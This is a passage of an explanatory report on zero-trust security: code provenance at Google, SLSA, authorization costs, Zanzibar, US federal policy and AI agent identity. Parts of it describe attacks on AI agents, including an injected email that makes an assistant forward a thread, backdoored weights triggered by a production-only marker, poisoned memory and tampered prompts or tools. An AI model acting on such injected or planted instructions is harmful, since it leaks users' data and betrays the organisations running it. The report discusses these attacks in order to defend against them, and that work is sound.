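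5. If they do, the controller starts the program and gives it an ALTS certificate in the name of Contacts. If they don't, the program never starts, even though the engineer has permission to deploy Contacts.

The default policy covers configuration as well as code, since a changed setting could redirect data just as a changed line of code could. The policy is also code, and changes to it need a second engineer's approval, so an insider can't loosen it alone. Google keeps the source for at least 18 months so that investigators can find out what ran.

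In its 2019 announcement, Google called this a move from "job identity" to "code identity". With a code identity, Contacts trusts a particular piece of reviewed code, rather than trusting the name Gmail and, indirectly, everyone who can run a program under that name. A malicious change can still get through if two engineers conspire, or if one engineer disguises it well enough to fool the reviewer.

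BAB blocks programs only when they are about to start. After that, a check at least once a day compares running programs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. A noncompliant program keeps running until somebody acts on the notice. In an emergency, an engineer can override the block and deploy unreviewed code, but has to give a reason. BAB records a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. An insider could abuse the override, but would find it hard to do so unnoticed.

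These checks would offer little protection on a machine whose operating system an intruder had replaced. When a Google server starts, it verifies the signatures on its firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and its kernel. Where the hardware allows, the verification relies on a security chip called Titan. Google ties each machine's credential to a list of permitted firmware and software versions, and the machine can't decrypt the credential if verification fails. Borg needs that credential to deliver certificates to services, so a machine that fails verification can't run those services.

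### Scale and exceptions

In June 2021, Google reported that it had used BAB for more than eight years and required it for all production workloads (Google, 2021). Borg was starting more than 4 billion containers a week in 2024, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). That figure counts every start of every copy of a program, so the number of distinct programs is far smaller.

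The mandatory check also has exceptions. Every service on Borg must have a policy, but the policy can turn BAB off if the service handles no sensitive data. Other services can opt out of the block at deployment for a good reason. Google also makes an exception for machine learning code that developers change too often for a person to review each version, and uses other controls there. The published figures are good evidence that a company can check provenance at enormous scale, but they don't show how many services have exceptions or how many attacks the check has stopped.

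Google teams first ran BAB in audit-only mode, which logged violations without blocking anything, and turned on enforcement after fixing them. Lees and Chuvakin later found that monitoring left the operations team repairing problems instead of preventing them, so new projects now usually start with enforcement on. Most Google teams already used the same repository, build system and review process, an advantage few companies share.

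### Signed images, SLSA and admission control

Kaczorowski and Baker, in *BeyondProd*, Google's launch announcement, list open-source software that other companies can use to build something similar. For code provenance, a company running Kubernetes needs roughly these parts:

| Part | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed image | Somebody with a particular key signed exactly this container image | Which source it came from and who reviewed it |
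| SLSA provenance | Which build platform made the program, and from what | Whether the code is safe or its producer honest |
| Admission control | Kubernetes refuses to start an image that breaks the policy | Anything that goes wrong after the start |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an open specification that Google based on BAB and gave to the Open Source Security Foundation in 2021. SLSA grades a build by how hard it would be to fake its provenance record:

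- **Level 0** requires nothing.
- **Level 1** requires a record of how the program was built. It helps catch mistakes, but anyone can forge it.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform to create and sign the record, which exposes changes made after the build.
- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform that keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps. This also protects against tampering during the build.

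Two attacks show the difference. At Codecov, which makes software for testing code, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for customers to download. A provenance record would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build. At SolarWinds, which makes network management software, attackers broke into the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. Level 2 might not have helped there, because the compromised platform could have signed a false record, but Level 3 would have made the attack harder.

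A high build level doesn't mean that anybody reviewed the source. SLSA (2025) added a separate *Source Track* for how people write, review and manage code in version 1.2, released that November. A program's build level also doesn't cover the libraries inside it. The shop's payments service could reach level 3 and still contain a library that somebody built on a laptop with no build record. The shop can check each library in the same way, but no single level covers the program and all its libraries.

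Connecting the code check to the certificate also takes more work than it did at Google, where one controller handles both. In Kubernetes, the admission controller controls which programs may start, and Istio or SPIRE issues the identity separately. If an administrator forgets to apply the admission policy to one namespace, an unapproved program there may still get a valid certificate. Tying the identity to a particular image, which SPIRE allows, would prevent this.

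### What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent needs a longer record, because much of what determines its behaviour isn't conventional code. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid SVID while running a compromised model. A useful provenance record would have to include at least the following:

| Component | What to record | Why this is difficult |
|---|---|---|
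| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | A hash of the weights and a history of their training | A company that rents a model over the internet can't inspect the weights and has to rely on the vendor |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | A hash of the approved text | Some agents assemble the prompt afresh for each task |
| Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does | The text and the tool's code | An outside supplier may change either without notice |
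| Settings | The list of available tools, spending limits and so on | A small change can look harmless to a reviewer |

Parts of such a record already exist. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how SLSA and the signing project Sigstore extend to records of a model's training, fine-tuning and deployment. But *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) finds that existing inventories mostly cover models, data, training and software components, and proposes one for the whole agent.

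Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that the other controls depend on this record. If an attacker replaces one of an agent's software libraries, the agent still authenticates correctly and requests only actions it is allowed to take. The log accurately records each decision but doesn't show that the agent is compromised.

They also argue that a check at deployment protects an agent less well than an ordinary service. After the check, a vendor can switch the model behind an internet address, and an edited tool description can change the agent's behavior without any change to code. Oswal and Cadeddu say that no conventional supply-chain tool checks these descriptions. This is a fair criticism when the agent downloads them from someone else's server while running, but it is too strong if a company stores them with its own reviewed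 configuration, where a policy like Google's would cover them.

Oswal and Cadeddu, who work at the agent software company Aurite AI, propose checking the provenance record before each action, not only at deployment. They have built their other four proposed controls into a system now in private trials, but it doesn't yet check provenance when an agent makes a request. Their case for this check is therefore a design argument without measurements to support it.

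### Tampered agents and misled agents

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, provide some measurements. They simulated organizations whose AI agents send each other requests. Before an agent acted, their software compared its model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. They tested five models, using several variations of each attack:

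| What the attacker changed | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0% | 100% |
| The tool | 81% | 100% |
| The system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, since a comparison with the approved version should catch any change it covers. The scores without the check are more informative because they show that agents can't be relied on to refuse when somebody has changed their instructions, and that nothing else in the simulation detected a swapped model. This is the best argument for provenance, which excludes a whole group of attacks without requiring the model to recognize them.

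A real deployment would need stronger checks than the simulation had. Nguyen and Husain identified the tool by its name and its place in the code, so an attacker who altered its contents but kept its name and place might have passed the check. The check also ran only once, when a request first arrived, and didn't cover other agents that the request reached later.

More importantly, the check doesn't protect an agent from instructions hidden in the data it reads, which Nguyen and Husain treat as a separate problem. Suppose a company runs two copies of an email assistant with identical weights, prompts, tools and settings, and both match the approved record. One summarizes an ordinary email thread. The other reads a thread in which a stranger has told the assistant to also forward the thread to all contacts, and it does so.

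A malicious receipt can also make the approved payments service harm the shop, but programmers can find and fix that bug, then approve a new version. An AI agent has to act on text it hasn't seen before to be useful, and the stranger exploits that same ability. Google's announcement describes code identity as trusting reviewed code "to have specific semantics", meaning to do something definite. A reviewer can confirm what a payments program does, but nobody can read a model's weights and list what the agent will do with every possible email.

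The weights may also contain a deliberate fault. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI financial adviser whose model an attacker has trained to favour certain investments when its prompt contains a particular marker. The agent passes its tests because the marker appears only in production. A hash would confirm only that these were the weights the company approved. A record of the training might lead investigators to the attacker, but only if it was accurate and complete.

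An agent's memory is even harder to cover because it changes with use. The same survey describes attacks that plant false information in one session for the agent to retrieve in a later one. A record made at deployment can't include a note the agent saves a week later, so the company would have to track the source of each note separately.

Provenance is still useful after something goes wrong. Oswal and Cadeddu note that without it, investigators struggle to tell whether the cause was a bad model decision, a manipulated tool description or a compromised library. If the email assistant forwards a confidential thread and every component still matches its approved version, investigators can set aside the possibility that someone altered a component after approval and start with the emails the assistant read.

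## What does it cost to authorize every request?

Authorizing a request takes time (*latency*). The check also has to be working when the request arrives (*availability*) and use current rules and permissions (*freshness*). Improving one of these usually makes another worse. A payments service that checks every call with a central server always gets the latest decision, but it has to wait for each one and can't take payments while the server is down. Reusing yesterday's decisions is faster and lets the service keep working during an outage, but it may accept a caller whose access an administrator withdrew this morning.

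### How long a check takes

Deciding whether to allow a request takes almost no time. *Cedar* (2024), which introduces a policy language of that name, measured a median of 4 to 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) per decision in a document-sharing example. These times exclude loading the data and handling the web request.

Asking a separate program for each decision takes longer. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) connected a MySQL database to a Cedar server on the same machine. The median time to read data rose from 1.38 to 1.44 milliseconds (ms), an increase too small to distinguish from normal variation. The Cedar server took about 1.6 ms per decision in a separate test, so much of this speed probably came from the database storing recent decisions. The server was just as fast with 10,000 policies as with 10, because Cedar uses an index to find the relevant ones. An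 engine that reads its policies one after another slows down as the list grows. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the median time for such an engine rose from 0.06 ms with 10 policies to 17 ms with 5,000 when the matching policy was last.

In a service mesh, most of the extra time is spent parsing the request. Mostafaei and Van Liempd found that Layer 7 checks in Cilium, which look at a request's method and path, added about three times as much latency and used about three times as much processor time as Layer 4 checks on the connection. Parsing accounted for 62% to 77% of the added latency. Once a proxy has parsed a request, checking another rule adds little time. The policy monitor in *SafeNom* (2026), which runs inside the Envoy proxy, added an average of 0.16 ms per call.

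Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, compared four meshes under heavy load. A client sent 3,200 requests a second to a server on the same machine, and the server waited 200 ms before each reply to imitate real work. Without a mesh, 99% of requests finished within 220 ms, a measure called the *99th percentile*.

| Mesh | 99th percentile | Added by the mesh | Extra processor cores, client and server together |
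|---|---|---|---|
| Istio with sidecars | 600 ms | 380 ms | 1.68 |
| Cilium | 440 ms | 220 ms | 0.20 |
| Linkerd | 310 ms | 90 ms | 0.51 |
| Istio ambient mode | 240 ms | 20 ms | 0.46 |

Encryption explains little of this, since mutual TLS without a mesh added at most 3%. Bremler Barr and colleagues traced much of Istio's delay to parsing web requests, which it did by default. Ambient mode did well partly because the test used only its ztunnel proxies, which can't check a request's method or path. Cilium also had less to process because it doesn't encrypt traffic between services on the same machine. The table is therefore better evidence of the overhead of authenticating connections than of authorizing each request, and all four meshes have changed since the test.

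Proxies also use memory. According to Istio's *Performance and Scalability*, a sidecar in version 1.24 that handles 1,000 requests a second needs about 60 MB and a fifth of a processor core. If a shop runs 300 sidecars, they use about 18 GB on top of what its own software needs. A ztunnel needs about 12 MB, and each machine runs only one.

### How rare delays add up

*Zero Trust Security Model Implementation in Microservices Architectures Using Identity Federation* (2025) reports that continuous verification, token exchanges and policy checks raised the average response time of a group of services from 210 to 250 ms. Most users wouldn't notice an extra 40 ms, but a few requests can be much slower than the average, and these matter more when one page depends on many checks.

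Suppose 99% of checks take 10 ms and the other 1% take a second. A search page has to check 100 documents at the same time and can't appear until the last check finishes. The chance that all 100 checks are fast is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of searches take at least a second. If only one check in 1,000 were slow, nearly 10% of searches would still be affected. This assumes the delays are independent. In practice, slow checks often happen together, for example when a server is overloaded, so fewer searches are slow, but each of those may be waiting for several slow checks.

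Overload can set in suddenly. In a stress test by Yelisetty and colleagues, one Cedar server handled 1,000 requests a second with a 99th percentile latency below 15 ms. At 1,200 a second, requests began to queue and the median latency exceeded one second, although none failed. Above 1,400, about a tenth of requests failed, and the slowest successful ones took more than 20 seconds. A company can divide requests among several servers, but it has to do so before the queue forms.

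### When the check is unavailable

An authorization service that is available 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If a checkout needs ten authorization checks in a row and they fail independently, all ten work about 99.9% of the time (0.9999^10), so the checkout is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. If all ten checks use the same central service, the checkout is unavailable for only about 53 minutes a year, but everything else that uses the service fails at the same time.

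The shop has to decide in advance what happens during those minutes. A system that *fails closed* refuses every request it can't check, so an outage blocks legitimate customers too. One that *fails open* lets those requests through, which suspends the protection until the outage ends. Failing open also gives an intruder a reason to cause an outage, for example by flooding the policy engine with requests.

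The right choice depends on the check. If the shop can't find out whether a customer has exceeded a limit of 100 searches an hour, it loses little by allowing another search. If it can't find out whether a caller may issue refunds, it should refuse. The shop can also keep using its last known answers for a limited time, which avoids both problems, but some of those answers may be out of date.

Yelisetty and colleagues designed their database extension to fail closed and tested it by cutting the network, crashing the Cedar server and returning damaged replies. None of these failures caused the database to grant access. The database still applied its built-in permissions, so users who had them could keep working.

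### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a fault in the system that checks incoming requests took down much of Google Cloud. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata copied in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), every request from outside goes through a layer that checks whether it is authorized and meets other conditions, such as the customer's quota. The layer's central program is called Service Control.

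On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control. It introduced the code region by region, but none of the policies in use at the time triggered the faulty part. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, the new code crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

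Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also hit Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first announcement. GitLab, which hosts software projects, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Programs already running on rented machines had less trouble because, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, the failure didn't directly affect existing infrastructure.

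The faulty code enforced quotas, not permissions, but both kinds of check depended on the same program. Google froze changes to Service Control immediately after the outage. For the longer term, it promised to switch on new code gradually, make programs wait a random time before reconnecting, and separate Service Control's functions so that each could fail open. It also promised to distribute copied data in stages, with time to detect errors.

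Failing open is a sensible fix for quotas, since the worst result is probably that some customers use more than their share for an hour. It would be dangerous for permissions, and the incident report does not specify which checks would fail open. Spreading data in stages also has a drawback. An administrator withdrawing a stolen account's access wants the change to reach everywhere in seconds, as the bad policy did. One compromise is to send individual revocations everywhere at once and rule changes more slowly.

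### Old answers and long-lived tokens

Systems avoid asking a central server about every request in three main ways, and each can leave them with old information:

- **Local policy copies.** Each enforcement point decides from its own copy of the rules, as Istio's proxies do, and may miss a recent change.
- **Decision caches.** The enforcement point stores an answer, such as "orders may read receipts", and reuses it for a set time.
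- **Self-contained tokens.** The recipient of a signed token, such as a JSON Web Token, checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it can't tell whether the issuer has since revoked the token.

A cache can be accurate if the system clears it whenever a policy changes. Yelisetty and colleagues offer a strict version, in which a change takes effect only after every connected database confirms that it has cleared its cache. If one database doesn't reply, the system cancels the change, so an unreachable database could stop an administrator from withdrawing someone's access. For companies that can't accept this, the system can instead allow old answers for a limited time.

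The risk of accepting an old token depends on how fast its holder works. Suppose an AI agent uses one-hour tokens and makes 20 calls a minute. An administrator revokes the misbehaving agent's access, but the services it calls check only the token's signature and expiry time, so the token still works until it expires. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the token has 30 minutes left on average, which is enough for 600 more calls. In the worst case, it has the full hour left, enough for 1,200. A person who opens one record a minute would open 30 records in the average case.

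| Token lifetime | Average time left after revocation | Calls in that time | Requests to the issuer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 600 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 150 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 50 | 288 |
| No token, central check at every call | None | None | 28,800 |

Shortening the lifetime from one hour to five minutes prevents 550 of the 600 calls and adds only 264 requests a day per agent to the issuer's load. Checking every call centrally prevents the remaining 50 but takes 100 times as many requests. As with SPIRE's certificates, shorter lifetimes also make an issuer outage more serious.

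### Sending the news of a revocation

Another solution is to keep the longer-lived token and tell the services that accept it when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body that develops identity standards, announced final versions of two specifications for this in September 2025. The *Shared Signals Framework* defines how one system delivers security events to another, and the *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* (CAEP) defines events about sessions and credentials.

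Suppose a company's login system issues tokens that a separate payroll application accepts. The login system is the *transmitter* and the payroll application is the *receiver*. When an administrator ends an employee's session, the login system sends a "session revoked" event that identifies the session. The payroll application can then refuse the employee's token before it expires. The event can include separate explanations for administrators and the user. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025), the explanation for the user mentions an access attempt from multiple regions.

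The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* covers "human or robotic users", so a company could use the same events for AI agents. If a signal reached every service within ten seconds, the agent in the example would make three or four more calls instead of 600.

The signals work only between systems that support them, and a receiver that is offline may get the event late. A receiver also has to keep a record of each revoked session until its token expires. Combining signals with short-lived tokens is therefore safer than relying on signals alone. Companies also need products that interpret the events the same way. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for two cases, revoked sessions and changed credentials.

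### Zanzibar

Google's central authorization service, Zanzibar, is fast and reliable enough, and its permission data current enough, for services such as Drive, Photos, Calendar and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works.

Zanzibar stores permissions as *relation tuples*, short statements of the form `object#relation@user`. With names in place of Google's numeric user IDs, three of them might be:

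```
doc:budget#viewer@ana
doc:budget#viewer@group:finance#member
group:finance#member@ben
```

These tuples mean that Ana may view the budget, that members of the finance group may view it, and that Ben is a member of that group. When Ben opens the budget, Drive queries Zanzibar to check whether he is a viewer. Zanzibar finds no tuple that gives Ben access directly, so it checks the finance group and finds him there. General rules reduce the number of tuples to store. For example, a single rule can make every editor a viewer, which avoids storing two tuples for each editor.

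Groups can contain other groups, and following a long chain of them is slow. For these cases, Zanzibar keeps a separate index called Leopard that lists all the groups inside each group, at any depth. To check whether Ben belongs to a group, Leopard compares that list with the groups he belongs to directly. Its median response time is less than 150 microseconds.

The hardest problem is making sure each check uses recent enough data. Google keeps copies of the tuples in more than 30 places around the world, and a nearby copy may be a few seconds behind. Suppose Ana removes Ben from a document and then asks Charlie to add next year's salaries to it. If a server checks Ben's access against a copy from before his removal, he can read the salaries. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

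Always using the newest data would prevent it, but servers on different continents would have to contact each other for every check. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token called a *zookie*, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Charlie saves the salaries, Drive asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with the current time.
2. Drive stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
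3. When Ben tries to open that version, Drive sends the zookie with its question.
4. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the zookie. Every such copy includes Ben's removal, so he can't open the document.

The zookie doesn't guarantee that every revocation takes effect immediately. If nobody had edited the document, Ben might have been able to open it for a little longer, but he would have seen only text he could already read before his removal. This compromise is reasonable for a document but would be less suitable for stopping an AI agent that is deleting files, since each deletion does new damage.

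Most documents haven't changed in the last few seconds, so a nearby copy is usually recent enough. Checks with a zookie more than ten seconds old were about 100 times as common as checks that needed newer data. Zanzibar also rounds evaluation times, for instance to the next ten seconds, so that many checks can share a stored result. If several identical checks arrive together, Zanzibar computes the result once while the rest wait for it.

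Zanzibar's caches answer only a small share of requests. On the servers that evaluate checks, about 10% of checks found a stored result, and another 12% waited for the result of an identical check. The caches mainly protect the database from sudden surges, such as when thousands of people open the same document. To shorten the slowest reads, Zanzibar sends a second copy of a delayed request to another server and uses whichever answer comes first. This helped about 1% of database reads, or 200,000 a second.

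Pang and colleagues report these figures, with the traffic and latency from one week in December 2018:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored permissions | More than 2 trillion tuples |
| Servers | More than 10,000 |
| Authorization checks at peak | About 4.2 million a second |
| Median latency | 3 ms |
| 95th percentile | 11 ms |
| 99th percentile | 20 ms |
| 99.9th percentile | 93 ms |
| Availability over three years | Above 99.999% |

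The latencies are weekly peaks, measured at Google's servers, for checks that didn't need very recent data. The availability figure is less strict than it looks, because an ordinary check counted as successful if the answer arrived within five seconds. Still, the results show that central authorization can work at a scale far beyond what most companies need. They are weaker evidence that another company could do the same, because Zanzibar relies on Google's global database, Spanner, and on precise clocks that let Google correctly order changes made in different places.

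### Checks on an AI agent

An AI agent is slow compared with the services in a mesh. If a model takes five seconds to choose its next action, a 10 ms check makes that step 0.2% longer. A task of 50 such steps takes more than four minutes, and the checks add half a second.

Even a fairly slow check adds little time. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a system that checks each action an agent wants to take and refuses it if the check is unavailable. Over 1,000 requests to the hosted version, the median check took 53 ms and the 99th percentile was between 71 and 77 ms, excluding network time. Looking up the agent's permissions took about 20 ms, evaluating the policy 15 ms and signing a record of the decision 10 ms. A local version had a higher median, 174 ms, because it ran each check in a separate Python process. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system, but the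 figures aren't especially flattering. The hosted check would add about 1% to a five-second step, and the local one about 3.5%.

The number of checks is also manageable for most companies. A thousand agents that each make 20 calls a minute produce about 333 checks a second, a third of what Yelisetty and colleagues' single Cedar server handled comfortably. Ten thousand agents would need several servers. But one agent action can set off dozens of calls between backend services, each with its own check, so the delays inside a mesh still matter.

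The computation needed for a check is therefore seldom a good reason to leave an agent's actions unchecked, but it matters more when the check requires judgement. Uchibeke says a screening call to a small second model takes 50 to 200 ms, but gives no measurement or source. Even 200 ms would add only 4% to a five-second step. A larger model that rereads the agent's whole conversation could take as long as the agent took to choose the action, and might also double the bill.

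Human approval is slower still. If an employee takes two minutes to approve an action, the agent could have completed 24 steps in that time. People who have to approve many actions also tend to stop reading the requests. A company can reasonably ask for approval before a large refund, but an agent that needed it before opening each of 50 files would spend an hour and 40 minutes waiting.

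## What do governments require for accounts that are not people?

US federal agencies must adopt zero trust, but the rules that bind them are mostly about how employees log in. In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 required each agency to plan a zero trust architecture. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set specific goals in *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (2022), a memo better known as M-22-09, and gave agencies until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet them.

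Executive orders and OMB memos bind federal agencies. NIST's publications on zero trust are guidance, and so is the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which agencies use to judge their progress. This guidance can still have some force, because OMB arranged its goals under the CISA model's five headings (identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data) and government auditors check agencies' plans against NIST's recommended steps.

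Even M-22-09 is inconsistent about how firmly it requires agencies to check devices. In its list of identity actions, OMB writes that agencies "must consider" at least one fact about the device when they authorize a user, such as whether its patches are up to date. In the task list at the end of the memo, OMB writes that agencies "should work to incorporate" this information. An agency that had made little progress could cite the second wording in its defense.

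### Strict rules for people

OMB is strictest about phishing. Suppose an employee at a benefits agency follows a link to a fake login page and enters a password and a six-digit code from a phone. The fake page passes both to the real site, which logs the attacker in as the employee. Attackers can automate this attack cheaply. A government smart card or a security key prevents it because its response to the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

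M-22-09 therefore contains detailed rules for human logins:

- Staff, contractors and partners must use a phishing-resistant method. For their routine access, agencies must stop accepting text messages, phone calls, one-time codes and push notifications as a second factor.
- Agencies must check the second factor at the application, not at the entrance to the network.
- Members of the public must have the option of a phishing-resistant login on any public site that supports a second factor.
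- Agencies must drop rules that force people to change passwords regularly or use special characters, because such rules lead to weaker passwords.

OMB also required each agency to make at least one moderately sensitive internal application fully usable over the public internet within a year, without a VPN. This was a good test of whether an agency had stopped relying on its network for security, because the application's own controls would have to protect it.

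The "users" in these rules are employees, contractors and business partners. The identity section mentions scripts only because OMB wants *people* to be able to log in through scripts and typed commands as well as through a web page.

### Much looser rules for services

OMB starts by quoting the Defense Department's reference architecture, in which no "actor, system, network, or service" is trusted and every user, device, application and transaction must be verified. This definition covers services, but few of the goals that follow apply it to programs that log in by themselves.

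| | People | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Phishing-resistant login required | Encrypted, authenticated web connections (HTTPS) required, but no specific rule for how the calling program proves its identity |
| Stored credentials | Detailed rules on passwords and account recovery | No specific rule on stored passwords or keys, or how long they last |
| Changes to running software | Not applicable | Agencies "should work toward" replacing software instead of editing it in place |

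The HTTPS rule is an improvement, since earlier federal policy encouraged encryption on internal networks without requiring it. But ordinary HTTPS authenticates only the server. Suppose the benefits agency has a program that downloads payment records from another department every night. HTTPS lets the program confirm that it has reached the right server and stops anyone on the network from reading the records, but it doesn't identify the program to the server. The program might identify itself with a key that somebody pasted into a configuration file three years ago. M-22-09 doesn't prohibit that, although it does prohibit the agency from letting an employee open the same records with a code from a text message.

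OMB's 2019 identity memo, M-19-17, told agencies to manage the digital identities of non-person entities as well as people. OMB's 2022 zero trust memo, M-22-09, builds on the earlier memo's rules for smart cards but adds no comparable rules for programs.

OMB's goal of replacing software instead of editing it also partly concerns people's access to servers. If an agency makes every change by deploying a fresh copy, engineers no longer need to log in to the servers, so the agency can withdraw most of their access. All copies of a service also run the same version, which makes the service more predictable but doesn't limit what it may request from other systems.

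The most useful rule for services, in the section on data, requires agencies that encrypt stored data in a commercial cloud to use key management tools that log every attempt to access that data. If an intruder takes over an application that is allowed to decrypt the data, a separate system still records each attempt, whether or not a person is involved, although the log doesn't prevent theft. OMB suggests that advanced agencies compare these records with what users were doing at the time, because a database read that no user triggered may come from an intruder. The nightly download would also look suspicious by this test, so the agency would need a list of its scheduled jobs.

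OMB's guidance on authorization comes close to NIST's stricter reading of zero trust. It says every request for access "should be evaluated" and agencies should be able to re-evaluate a session while it is active. OMB also wants agencies to rely less on fixed roles, such as "caseworker", and more on attributes, such as the caseworker's office, the state of the laptop and the sensitivity of the record. An agency could apply the same method to its software, but OMB explains it only in terms of users and their devices.

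### Changes since 2022

The Trump administration has withdrawn or replaced several policies around M-22-09. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a memo that rescinded two earlier memos on software supply chains. Agencies no longer have to obtain formal statements from vendors about how securely the vendors develop software, but may still ask for them. The statements were much weaker than the provenance records that Google checks, but the requirement to obtain them was a binding rule about the code an agency's services run.

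CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that the administration also replaced its predecessor's memo on logging. M-22-09 was not one of the two memos OMB rescinded, and auditors were still measuring agencies against OMB's zero trust guidance in November 2026.

The newest identity memo, OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), issued on 31 August, is again about people. It makes Login.gov, a single government login, the standard way for members of the public to sign in to agency websites. It leaves "enterprise identity", which covers an agency's own accounts, to the agency.

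The Defense Department has a separate zero trust strategy with a target date of fiscal 2027, and some of its planned activities are for non-person entities. The military side of government routinely names these entities, but the term is used loosely. The National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase*, a guidance document, describes zero trust as continuous authentication and authorization of every person, every "device/Non-Person Entity" and every application. The term can cover both a laptop and a program that moves money between accounts, which need quite different checks.

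### Two years after the deadline

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, a review of zero trust planning at 22 large civilian agencies. As of August, nearly two years after the deadline, five agencies had addressed all the guidance GAO selected from OMB and NIST. Many of the other 17 blamed a shortage of staff and money.

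*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the five as the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. The headline overstates the audit, because GAO compared the agencies' *plans* with the guidance. An agency among the five may still have unfinished systems, and one among the 17 may have good protection that it documented badly. The review is therefore only weak evidence of how many agencies met the 2024 goals, and it provides no evidence of how many intrusions zero trust has prevented.

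Bracken's account is better evidence about whether agencies can describe their own progress. OMB's guidance includes documenting the maturity, on CISA's scale, of every high-value asset and every system where a breach would have a high impact. Bracken reports that 13 agencies had done this fully, six partially and three not at all. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central zero trust plan, and its officials told GAO that they instead track progress across the department's many component agencies.

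GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the "actors" in their systems. The term comes from NIST's steps for moving to zero trust, where Rose and colleagues explain that the subjects an organization has to identify can include service accounts. GAO's recommendation covers actors of every kind, so the unidentified ones may not be programs. But service accounts are easier to overlook than employees, because a human resources department keeps a list of employees and removes them when they leave. Nobody can decide whether the benefits agency's nightly download should still have access if there is no record of it.

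GAO made 40 recommendations, which it can't force agencies to carry out. Thirteen of the 17 agencies agreed with theirs, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed.

### NIST's warning from 2020

SP 800-207 includes a short section on non-person entities in its discussion of threats to a zero trust architecture. The section covers only artificial intelligence and other software that helps *run* the architecture, for example by changing access rules in place of a human administrator. Rose and colleagues expected such programs to authenticate in some way when they connected to other systems, but described the method as an "open issue".

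Rose and colleagues considered mistakes the biggest risk of using automated security tools. A tool that can suspend accounts might flag the payroll office's month-end work as an attack and lock everyone out, or classify an intruder's activity as normal and do nothing. They recommended regularly reviewing the tool's decisions and adjusting it.

Their other warnings have held up better than the ranking. They pointed out that a program may need only a stored key to do administrative work, while a person also needs a second factor. An attacker who steals that key could impersonate the program. An attacker who can interact with the program might instead "trick the agent" into granting more access or doing a task the attacker isn't authorized to do.

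These two attacks need different defences. Short-lived certificates such as SPIFFE's have since made impersonation much harder. But they don't help if an attacker tricks the security tool into restoring a suspended account, because the tool then sends the request itself.

SP 800-207 also discusses Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal monitoring programme meant to establish, among other things, who is using the network. It notes that these users include non-person entities "that may be performing autonomous actions". OMB made civilian agencies take part, but the firm requirement in M-22-09 is for an inventory of devices. An agency could list all its servers without listing the autonomous programs that run on them.

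### NIST's questions about AI agents

NIST returned to the subject in February 2026 with a draft from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which had also organized the 19 zero trust builds. The draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. It contains no requirements and consists largely of questions, including how zero trust principles can apply to an agent's authorization.

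The hardest question is how to establish least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Suppose a city planning office uses an agent to answer complaints about late building permits. One complaint may require only the permit database, another an inspector's calendar, and a third the file of a legal dispute with the builder. If an administrator grants access to all three, the agent has far more access than it needs for most complaints, but with the permit database alone it can't finish some of its work. Recording a month of calls works fairly well for deciding what access an ordinary service needs, but an agent's next complaint may require something that none of the earlier ones did.

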